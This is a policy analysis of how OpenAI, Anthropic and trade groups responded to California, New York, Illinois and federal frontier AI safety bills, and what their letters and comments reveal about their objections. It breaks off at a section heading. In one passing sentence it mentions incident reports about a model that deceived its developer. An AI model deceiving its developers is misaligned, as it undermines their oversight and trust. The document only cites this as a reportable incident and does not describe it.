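Critics said that Lehane was asking California to replace its law while calling the change harmonisation. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), which sets out this charge most fully, defines harmonising two sets of rules as aligning their definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each regulator keeps its power to enforce. It defines substitution as letting compliance with one set automatically satisfy the other, so that the second regulator has nothing left to do. Several of the essay's quotations from the letter do not match the text that OpenAI published, but the distinction also applies to the published text.

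The essay adds that California would lose SB 53's publication requirement, since the Code is voluntary and treats publication as optional. Federal evaluations concentrate on national security, may involve classified material, and do not have to become public. Californians might therefore learn nothing from either route about how a company handled a dangerous model.

Lehane's defence was that a state lacks the capacity for the reviews and testing possible under national frameworks, especially where testers need sensitive information and national security expertise. The critics concede part of this, since California should not test models against classified knowledge of biological weapons.

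But SB 53 did not require California to test anything, since companies assess their own models. The capacity argument would be strong against a bill that set up a state testing laboratory. Against SB 53 it has some force only on minor points, such as whether the state's emergency office has the staff to understand a report about a model that deceived its developer, or to keep that report secure. Lehane did not make that narrower argument.

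### Whether the 2025 letter counts as opposition

Lehane never named SB 53 or used the word "oppose", so researchers will record OpenAI's position on the bill differently depending on their method.

| Method | OpenAI's position on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Read the label on the letter | None |
| Look up the registered positions in the committee's analysis of September 2025 | None |
| Ask what the company said later | Did not oppose |
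| Work out what the request would have done | Opposed the bill's application to OpenAI, though not its passage |
| Follow outside observers | Opposed |

OpenAI probably left the label off deliberately, since it has labeled its position in other letters. Kwon's 2024 letter carried the word "OPPOSE". OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an August letter to Newsom about a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, has the heading "SUPPORT".

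In the later statement, from October 2025, Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. This matches the wording of the letter. But the bill had become law by then and Kwon was answering critics, so he had a reason to describe the company's conduct mildly.

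At the time, however, The Safe Harbor Trap treated the letter as an attempt to bypass SB 53, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported Lehane's request right after listing opponents' complaints about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. It added that opponents were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Wiener may therefore have known much better than any later researcher where each company stood.

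The Code and SB 53 work as a matched pair only for a company that accepted one and resisted the other. OpenAI qualifies only if Lehane's letter counts as resistance. Google and Microsoft signed the Code, but the committee's lists for SB 53 include neither company as a supporter or an opponent, so they don't provide a second example. Their recorded complaints are about SB 1047, which was much stricter.

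OpenAI's position in August 2025 is probably best described as a request for an exemption. Lehane did not say whether the company would fight, tolerate or support the bill if California refused. Google, by contrast, had registered its position on SB 1047 as "oppose unless amended".

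## Changes companies asked for, and what they did when they got them

California did not adopt the exemption that Lehane proposed, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have backed SB 53 in return. The legislature did make many of the changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic had requested from a committee in 2024, and Anthropic then told the governor what it thought of the amended bill. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI supported two bills that Illinois senators were considering, one that would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits and another that would make them hire auditors.

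### Why amendments are good evidence

A company takes a position on a whole bill, but an amendment changes only some of its clauses. The state and legislature stay the same, and often the month does too. If the company then changes its position, the burden of venue (V) in the earlier model cannot explain why. The burden of precedent (P) probably cannot either, because a state that passes the amended bill still sets an example for others. The reason is probably in the clauses that changed.

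In that model, two invented companies, A and B, both opposed the state bill. After the state removed the duplicate paperwork, only Company A dropped its opposition.

It can be hard to tell why a company changed its position after an amendment. Sponsors usually change several clauses at once. They also often do so when a bill is close to passing, and the bill's better prospects may change what the company expects to happen if it holds out. A change of position is therefore most informative when the company named its conditions beforehand and responded soon after the amendment.

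### Anthropic's conditions for SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, said Anthropic would not support the bill as it stood. It would support the bill if the legislature made every change on the company's list, and might support it if the legislature made only some.

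Dempsey's main complaint was that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred, if it judged the company's safety plan inadequate. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance on the plans. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so state officials could easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities.

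Under the exchange Dempsey proposed, developers would have to publish a safety plan and follow it, but they would decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic danger. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share liability even if someone else had used its model to cause the harm. Dempsey accepted that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, but argued that a developer can train its model to refuse to help.

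Anthropic was volunteering to accept a version of the liability that Meta had complained about a month earlier, when Meta objected to being liable for scenarios it was not equipped to prevent. A company that objected to liability would be unlikely to suggest this.

The offer may have been cheap, though. Suppose that detailed state rules would cost a company 5 points every year, and that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with 100,000 points of damage. If the company is worth only 2,000 points, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected yearly liability is:

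0.001 × 2,000 = 2

Anthropic would prefer liability to the rules even if it cared only about money. Dempsey's proposal therefore shows that the company disliked state-prescribed precautions more than being sued, not that it was indifferent to lawsuits.

Dempsey objected partly to the regulator. He said the new agency would lack experience building frontier models and might harm companies because of its political agenda. But he was willing to let another California agency narrow the range of models the bill covered, and he thought enforcing rules before harm occurred might make sense in a more mature industry. He objected mostly to the content and timing of the rules, and a similar federal agency would have raised much the same problem.

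### Anthropic's verdict on the amended bill

On 15 August the committee passed the bill with significant amendments that Senator Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

Six days later, in a letter to Governor Newsom signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it described compliance as probably feasible.

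Amodei still had doubts about enforcement before harm. The Frontier Model Division was gone, but the state's Government Operations Agency could now set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before any harm. Amodei added that the legislature had not dealt with Anthropic's complaints about checks on cloud customers, short reporting deadlines and broad whistleblower protection.

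The table follows Anthropic's main requests through SB 1047 and two later laws that it backed.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Mostly, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| Little enforcement before harm | Mostly, but courts could order compliance | Fines for breaking disclosure and reporting rules or the company's own plan | As in SB 53, plus missed audits |
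| Quality of the plan affects liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, with some powers moved elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | Yes | No |
| No duty to check cloud customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | No | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed | Supported |

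Companies sometimes supported bills that lacked changes they had requested. Dempsey wrote that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to an incident, but Anthropic supported SB 315, which has a 72-hour deadline. The company may have become better at reporting quickly, or the deadline may never have mattered much.

More surprisingly, Anthropic accepted the loss of the link between a company's safety plan and its liability, which Dempsey had called the core of his proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that, without stronger incentives, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. Yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which lacks that link, and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic did hold on to its request about enforcement before harm. It may have decided that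 getting half of what it wanted in a law was better than getting nothing.

OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 and Amodei's letter are both dated 21 August, so the two companies were responding to the same text. Both preferred federal rules in principle. Amodei doubted that Congress would act soon enough, while Kwon wanted California to leave the matter to Congress anyway. A preference for federal rules doesn't by itself make a company oppose a state bill, because companies can disagree about what should happen if Congress doesn't act. Anthropic said that some of its competitors had not adopted safety plans and that nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about theirs, which is one reason to think that having no law would be bad.

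### The changes to New York's RAISE Act

Lawmakers changed RAISE even more than SB 1047. They cut the ban on risky releases, the annual audit and the whistleblower protections, and adopted much of California's wording. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), attributes the removal of the audit to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The phrase could refer to developers, investors or trade groups, and it doesn't link any one company to a particular clause.

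The changes to RAISE address different objections. Dropping the audit saves companies money, and dropping the ban on risky releases removes a source of penalties. Copying California's wording reduces duplicate work and may reassure a company that fears fifty different laws, since two matching states make it easier for a third to follow. Lawmakers made all these changes in one package, so any of them could explain why a company went from opposing RAISE to accepting it.

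Companies' later statements don't establish where OpenAI or Anthropic stood on the stricter version. In April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had collaborated with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Collaborating could mean helping a bill pass or helping to weaken it, and the spokesperson was speaking after lawmakers had settled on the milder text. The sponsors' complaint of August 2025 doesn't establish the two companies' positions either, because it was about critics of the bill in general.

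Within two months after New York's final amendment, the Illinois legislature passed a similar law with an annual audit, and both companies supported it. Unless they had changed their minds by then, the audit alone was probably not what either company found unacceptable in New York.

### OpenAI's liability bill in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Cutinello (2026) described it as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. A company has more say over a bill it proposes than over one it responds to, so SB 3444 should be a better guide to what OpenAI wanted than OpenAI's letters about Wiener's bills.

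The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

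Suppose a company carelessly omits chemical weapons from the tests in its protocol, and its model then helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. Under SB 3444, if the company had followed its protocol and published its report, the victims' families could not have recovered damages for its negligence. If the attack had injured only 50 people, the bill would not have protected the company. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because proving that a company intentionally caused such a harm would be very hard.

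The bill also contained a version of the clause Lehane had asked California to adopt. A company with a similar safety protocol could qualify for the shield by agreeing to follow the EU Code or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. The Illinois clause was somewhat stricter than Lehane's proposal, since the testing agreement had to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. Lehane had worried about liability for smaller developers, but in Illinois the same two routes protected the largest ones.

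The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. A company interested only in the shield would have had little reason to want this clause, unless it expected Congress to pass a similar shield. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, and the clause is consistent with that hope.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis, who credits *Wired* with first reporting the company's opposition. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

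SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition to the bill is evidence that liability is not its main objection. So is its request in 2024 for more liability after a catastrophe. But Anthropic had little to lose by opposing the bill. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic could present itself as more responsible than a rival with which it was already feuding.

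In May OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill's central clause. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, which Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes from Transformer. Little of the bill remains without the safe harbor. The bill did not require developers to publish anything, and a company that published nothing would lose the safe harbor but face no other penalty. It is hard to see what else in the bill as written OpenAI could have supported, although it may have hoped that lawmakers would turn the publication conditions into duties.

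OpenAI changed its position after a month of public criticism, and no amendment to SB 3444 prompted the change. By Broockman's reasoning, the company's statements before the criticism are the better guide to its preference. The May testimony shows that OpenAI was unwilling to keep defending the shield in public.

### The audit bill

On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's frontier safety bill replaced the whole text of SB 315, which had been filed in January 2025. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 3444 went back to the Assignments committee the day after the Senate vote, according to BillTrack50 (2026). SB 3444's sponsor, Cunningham, soon became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315.

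The table compares the first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, with the Assembly's 19 May amendment, which rewrote it.

| Provision | 11 May | 19 May | Effect on large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Lighter |
| Who may audit | Any third party | Experienced auditors with no financial stake | Mixed |
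| What auditors report | Any instance of noncompliance | Material deviations, with explanations | Lighter |
| State access to the audit report | Redactions only where federal law required | Redactions also for trade secrets and security | Lighter |
| Private lawsuits | Only the attorney general could seek fines | The same, with an explicit statement that the act creates no right to sue | Slightly lighter |
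| Credit for equivalent federal rules | Incident reporting only | The whole act, if the federal rule requires similar audits | Lighter |
| Filings and fees | None | Yearly disclosure statement and a share of running costs | Heavier |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | Unchanged | None |

The change to the clause on private lawsuits was smaller than it seems. The first version already let only the attorney general seek fines. The new sentence made it harder for a court to infer that private citizens could also sue over violations. The families in the nerve-agent example could sue for negligence under either version.

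The state emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans made recommendations for the amendments, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Schweikert doesn't list OpenAI or say who asked for which change, but one change clearly came from a complaint by John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who said on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

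Lawmakers also added a clause under which a model's original developer would not count as the developer of a version made by someone else. They deleted it two days later, in an Illinois General Assembly amendment of 21 May. The clause was close to the protection Meta had wanted from SB 1047, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept supporting the Illinois bill without it.

Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that both companies backed SB 315 throughout its passage, so their support did not depend on the amendments. They supported it when it still set the first audit for January 2027, less than eight months away. They may have expected the amendments to delay the audit, since Anthropic was helping to shape them, but even the final version gave both companies more work than any other state did.

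### Liability against cost in Illinois

OpenAI supported a bill that would have reduced its liability at almost no cost to the company. A month later it supported another, SB 315, that left its liability for harm unchanged and added audits, filings and fees. A company that objected mainly to compliance costs would have had good reason to oppose SB 315, or at least to ask legislators to remove the audit requirement, as OpenAI had in New York. OpenAI's support for the bill is strong evidence that compliance costs were not decisive for it by May 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was smaller and had no state frontier law to comply with.

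The evidence on liability suggests the opposite, but it is less complete. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have let the state claim damages, then proposed SB 3444 and supported SB 315. A company that objected to liability would have taken these positions. But OpenAI told Illinois lawmakers that it backed SB 315 as part of an effort to create a national standard, and wanting a model for a national law could also explain them. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing how OpenAI responded to a bill with the same duties as SB 315 that also made developers pay damages for catastrophes.

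Anthropic's positions are easier to reconcile. In both states it accepted duties to publish a plan and follow it, and it either asked for liability after a catastrophe or opposed removing that liability. Its specific requests were about how the state would judge its precautions. A legislator who wanted Anthropic's support would probably have done better to change what officials or auditors could decide than to limit lawsuits.

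### When a request is a bargaining move

Companies ask for what they think they can get, so the fact that Dempsey didn't ask the committee to drop SB 1047 doesn't show whether Anthropic would have preferred no bill. A company may also ask for changes it doesn't expect to get, so that it can give them up later. Anthropic's acceptance of a 72-hour deadline in Illinois is consistent with this tactic, but also with a real change of view.

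A legislature can learn as much from the requests it refuses as from the ones it grants. If a company backs the bill anyway, the refused requests were not essential. A lawmaker can learn this earlier by asking the company to rank its requests. Anthropic's July letter firmly promised support only if the whole list was granted, so Wiener had to guess which half would be enough.

A company may also accept a concession and keep opposing the bill. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and most enforcement before harm occurs, but the main opponents still opposed the bill. In a letter to Newsom dated 22 August, a week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto, arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. Three days earlier, members of Congress had written to the Assembly's speaker, welcoming the amendments' "additional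 flexibility and clarity" but still finding substantial problems with the bill's underlying construct (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

A company that keeps opposing a bill after winning a concession may have had another objection all along, like Company B in the invented example, or it may have asked for the change only to weaken a bill it expected to fight anyway. Outsiders can seldom tell which, but a sponsor can guard against the second possibility by asking for a written commitment before making the change. Anthropic had given the sponsor such a commitment. The sponsor met about half of its terms, and Anthropic sent a letter that stopped short of endorsing the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill five weeks later.

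## Comments to federal agencies and positions on federal bills

Companies choose which state bills to write about, so their letters address different questions at different times. When a federal agency invites public comments, it asks every company the same question with the same deadline, and each company replies under its own name. Differences between the replies are therefore more likely to reflect differences between the companies.

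In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan, which would set out the Trump administration's AI policy. Companies could raise any issue, including state law, so their replies show what they would ask for when they weren't responding to a draft. Companies also gave up nothing by asking for too much. A company that didn't mention state law may have had no view on it, or may have preferred not to put its view in writing.

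A company that tells a state to leave the matter to Congress has not said what Congress should do. Its comments to federal agencies can help show why it opposed the state rule. If it objects only to states setting the rule, it should accept a strong federal one, but if it objects to the rule's cost or liability, it should want state law removed even when Congress puts nothing in its place.

### OpenAI's reply to the White House

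OpenAI's reply, dated 13 March 2025, suits this test because it names a California bill and describes what should replace state law. Lehane (2025) made five sets of proposals and put preemption first. He wanted the Commerce Department to run a new federal framework, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the office that later became CAISI. Companies would work with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

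In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes him saying that part of the incentive to cooperate should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

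Lehane's regulatory proposals included no mandatory duty for developers, although he wrote in a list of general principles that they should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. By the test, this is evidence of an objection to content, because the proposals would exempt companies that cooperated from state frontier rules and put nothing binding in their place.

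The reply is also more open about liability than OpenAI's letters to California. Lehane asked for "liability protections", including preemption, for participating companies and complained that some state liability regimes created uncertainty for "AI companies of all sizes".

Anthropic dealt with the same administration and still asked for a national standard, which weakens the explanation that OpenAI may have tailored its request to its reader. When OpenAI made the request, the administration was less than two months old and wanted fewer rules, so asking for mandatory testing might have seemed pointless. In a public statement later that year, however, Amodei said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard, that he had proposed one months earlier, and that the company was ready to work with both parties on it.

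Lehane also cited "781 and counting" state AI bills that year. Only a few concerned frontier models, and the relief he sought covered only frontier security, so the number greatly overstated the problem his proposal would solve. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in all of 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, but SB 53 and RAISE were the only frontier safety laws that states enacted that year. Lehane's figure is better understood as a warning about what states might do next, which would make it a precedent objection.

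### The same company before two audiences

Five months later, Lehane wrote to Newsom about California's rules. Broockman advised comparing what one speaker tells different audiences, which is easy to do with these two documents.

| Subject | To the White House, March 2025 | To California, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier rules | Congress should exempt companies that cooperate with federal testers | California should lead, and treat such companies as compliant |
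| European rules | A burden when states copy them | Signing the EU Code should count as compliance |
| Liability | Protection for participating companies of all sizes | A danger to smaller developers |
| Duties for developers | None proposed | Those in a framework the company has already accepted |

What Lehane said about Europe changed the most. In March he warned that some states were modelling their laws on the EU's AI regulation, and that those laws could impose burdensome requirements and weaken national security. In August he proposed a European document as a substitute for Californian law.

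Lehane may not have contradicted himself, since the Commission didn't publish the Code until July and the state bills he had in mind in March may have copied other parts of the AI Act. But he presented European rules as a threat when addressing a White House that disliked them and as a model when addressing a governor who might not, so neither description is a reliable guide to OpenAI's opinion of them.

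In both documents, OpenAI proposes that companies that agree to voluntary federal testing should avoid state duties. The idea appeared again in Illinois in February 2026, as one of the ways to qualify for the liability shield in SB 3444. OpenAI therefore put it to a Republican White House, a Democratic governor and a Democratic state legislature within a year. Because OpenAI made the same request to such different audiences, the request probably reflects what the company wanted better than the arguments around it do.

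OpenAI's objection in this period was probably not only about who wrote the rules, since that concern alone would have given it no reason to prefer a federal arrangement without enforceable duties. This preference doesn't show whether OpenAI cared more about the compliance work, the penalties or the laws that might follow, because the exchange would have helped with all three.

### Removing state law and putting nothing in its place

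In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, without any federal rules to replace theirs. Supporters later cut the period to five years, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The next table shows what a company with a single objection should think of this clause and of two kinds of federal law.

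| Main objection | State law removed, nothing in its place | Strong federal rule as a ceiling | Strong federal rule as a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (cost or liability) | Supports | Opposes, unless it expects the states to be worse | Opposes |
| Venue | Supports, if it expects Congress to act later | Supports | Dislikes the state powers that remain |
| Precedent | Supports | Supports | Dislikes the state laws that may follow |
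| None of these strongly held | Opposes | Supports | Supports |

Support for the moratorium therefore reveals little about a company's objections. Companies that worried about costs, distrusted state legislatures or feared fifty new laws would all have welcomed it. It also covered almost every kind of state AI law, and in July 2025 no state had enacted a frontier safety law. A company could have supported it because of rules on hiring software or chatbots while having no opinion on SB 53.

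Opposition to the moratorium is much more informative, because none of the four objections would lead a company to oppose it. Anthropic did oppose it. Amodei objected that it blocked state action without offering a federal alternative, and he connected this to the company's support for SB 53. "AI is moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act," he wrote. Anthropic preferred one federal rule to many state ones but would rather have state rules than no rules.

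Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is less likely than its opposition to SB 3444 to have been an easy way to look responsible. The White House and many Republicans in Congress supported the moratorium, and a company that sells to the federal government takes some risk by opposing them. Anthropic's position was also consistent with its 2024 request that California impose binding duties.

It is harder to say which developers supported the moratorium. Fisher Phillips writes that technology companies and AI developers were hoping for a federal standard that would wipe out state rules, but this describes the industry, not individual companies. A company may also hope for a federal standard without wanting ten years with no standard at all. OpenAI's March request overlapped with the moratorium but covered only frontier security and only the companies that cooperated, so it would be unfair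 to count OpenAI as a supporter based on that request alone.

The White House and its allies tried again that November, through the annual defence bill, and Congress dropped that attempt too.

### Why the 2026 round of comments is less useful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, invited comments on state AI laws in July 2026, with a deadline of 31 July. Broadband Breakfast reports that the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on implied preemption, the doctrine that federal law can override a state law even if Congress never explicitly said so.

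This request concerns a different kind of law from the 2025 exercise, though the two look similar. The proposal follows from a presidential order about states that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as the example and accused it of making companies change what their models produce to suit the state's ideology. Colorado's governor had signed a milder replacement for that act in May.

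A developer could agree with the FTC about Colorado and still support every frontier safety law, because SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 don't tell a company what its models may say. A developer's comment on the proposal would therefore be poor evidence of its position on those laws. xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado act is poor evidence for the same reason, and it fits the earlier impression that the company's objections depend on a rule's subject.

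### Three versions of a federal bill

Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill is a better source, because companies and trade groups have commented on it as it changed. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

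That clause covered much more than frontier safety. Trahan's office said the clause would displace California's law on training data, which xAI is challenging in court, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content. The office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that their duties would move into federal law and state attorneys general would help enforce them. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum.

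The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and the frontier safety part became the FRONTIER Act of 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the new clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy. California's training data law isn't about catastrophic risk, so it would probably survive. A company that mainly wants to escape that law would therefore gain less from the July bill than from the June draft.

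The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause applies to existing laws. A court might decide that the word exempts SB 53, although the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the clause's targets.

The July bill would also cover some companies that the June draft left out. Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Under the June draft, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would not have had these duties.

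The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to enforce its federal duties. It therefore resolves only half of a venue objection, because Congress would write the rule but California's attorney general could still bring the case. When Kwon opposed SB 1047 in 2024, he complained about the attorney general's role as well as about states writing the rules. If a company now supported the July bill without asking Congress to remove the state enforcers, it would be hard to believe that state enforcement had been a serious part of its objection.

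On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that replaced the July clause with a floor. The July bill requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, while California requires none. Large developers would have to be audited under either version. If California later required an audit every six months, the July clause would probably block that requirement, but a floor would allow it.

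A floor would also require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective," and Broadband Breakfast asked the experts on its December panel who that would be. SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill on audits, but it has whistleblower protections that the July bill lacks. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, California would keep the parts that went further, but if they compared whole laws, companies could argue for years about which one was stronger.

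### Who backed which version

| Version | Effect on state law | Developers' public reactions | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Bars state laws on AI development for three years | OpenAI was positive; Anthropic set a condition for preemption | Two trade groups in support; consumer and labour groups against |
| July bill | Bars new state duties in three areas | None among the organisations Trahan's office quoted | Praise from nine policy and advocacy organisations |
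| November outline | Displaces only weaker state laws | No public answer | CCIA wants a harmonised national approach |

Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two trade groups among the June draft's supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The opponents included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that some industry groups also opposed the draft.

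Of all the developers, OpenAI came closest to endorsing the draft. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 15 July that the draft was "a productive step forward" and that many of its provisions were "worthy of support". He didn't say which provisions or mention the preemption clause, but he listed duties that Congress should impose on the most advanced developers, including independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections. By the test, a company that accepts all these duties from Congress does not object strongly to content. This describes OpenAI in July 2026, but 16 months earlier Lehane had asked the White House for a purely voluntary scheme.

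Lehane's support for federal duties might also be defensive preemption. By July three states had enacted frontier AI laws, and OpenAI would face audits in Illinois whether or not Congress acted. A federal audit would add little work, and a federal ceiling would stop other states from adding requirements.

Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The company wanted independent tests for the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous releases. The July bill includes versions of both through its licensed verifiers and emergency orders.

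Anthropic asked for this federal power during a dispute with the federal government. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had rejected its request to reconsider. Anthropic could not count on friendly treatment from a federal regulator, so asking for the power is fairly good evidence that it accepts strong federal rules. The dispute might also help to explain why Anthropic wanted state laws to survive until Congress had replaced them.

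The July bill drew warmer reactions, but they came from other quarters. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* quotes people at nine organisations:

- the Institute for Law & AI
- Fathom
- the Alliance for a Better Future
- Secure AI Now
- the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)
- Encode AI
- the Carnegie Endowment
- the Foundation for American Innovation
- the Canary Institute for AI Policy

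None of these research, policy and advocacy groups develops frontier models. Their enthusiasm for the bill varied. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while Encode AI, which had cosponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, said important issues remained. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

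The absence of developers from this list is weak evidence that they opposed the bill. A congressional office chooses whom to quote, and a Democrat under pressure over preemption had good reason to show support from safety groups rather than from the companies the bill would regulate. Companies may also have told the sponsors privately that they could accept the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. He didn't name the companies or say whether they would accept audits without preemption.

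The trade group TechNet, a network of technology executives, commented on both versions without endorsing either. In June its president, Linda Moore, said she hoped for national rules that would avoid a "patchwork of conflicting state regulation". Her statement on the July bill did not mention the states and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". Moore may have liked the narrower preemption less, but two short press statements are not enough to establish that.

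Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, changed its position for clearer reasons. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause reached too far, and it backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause. Lori Trahan's office announced the endorsement and had every reason to present it as a success, but the group had stated its objection before the sponsors made the change that addressed it. No developer has left a comparable record on the federal bill.

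### A Senate plan that resembles SB 1047

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter federal bill in September 2026. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

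The plan resembles SB 1047, which also required reasonable care and forbade some releases. In his 2024 letter, Kwon argued almost entirely that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and he criticised none of SB 1047's specific duties. If that letter gave OpenAI's real reasons, the company should be able to accept a duty of care from Congress. If it instead asks senators to keep the override of state law but drop the duty of care or the power to block releases, its main objection in 2024 was probably not to regulation by a state. OpenAI's views on these duties may have changed in two years, though, so its answer would be better evidence of its current views than of its reasons in 2024.

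### What a company's answer to a floor would show

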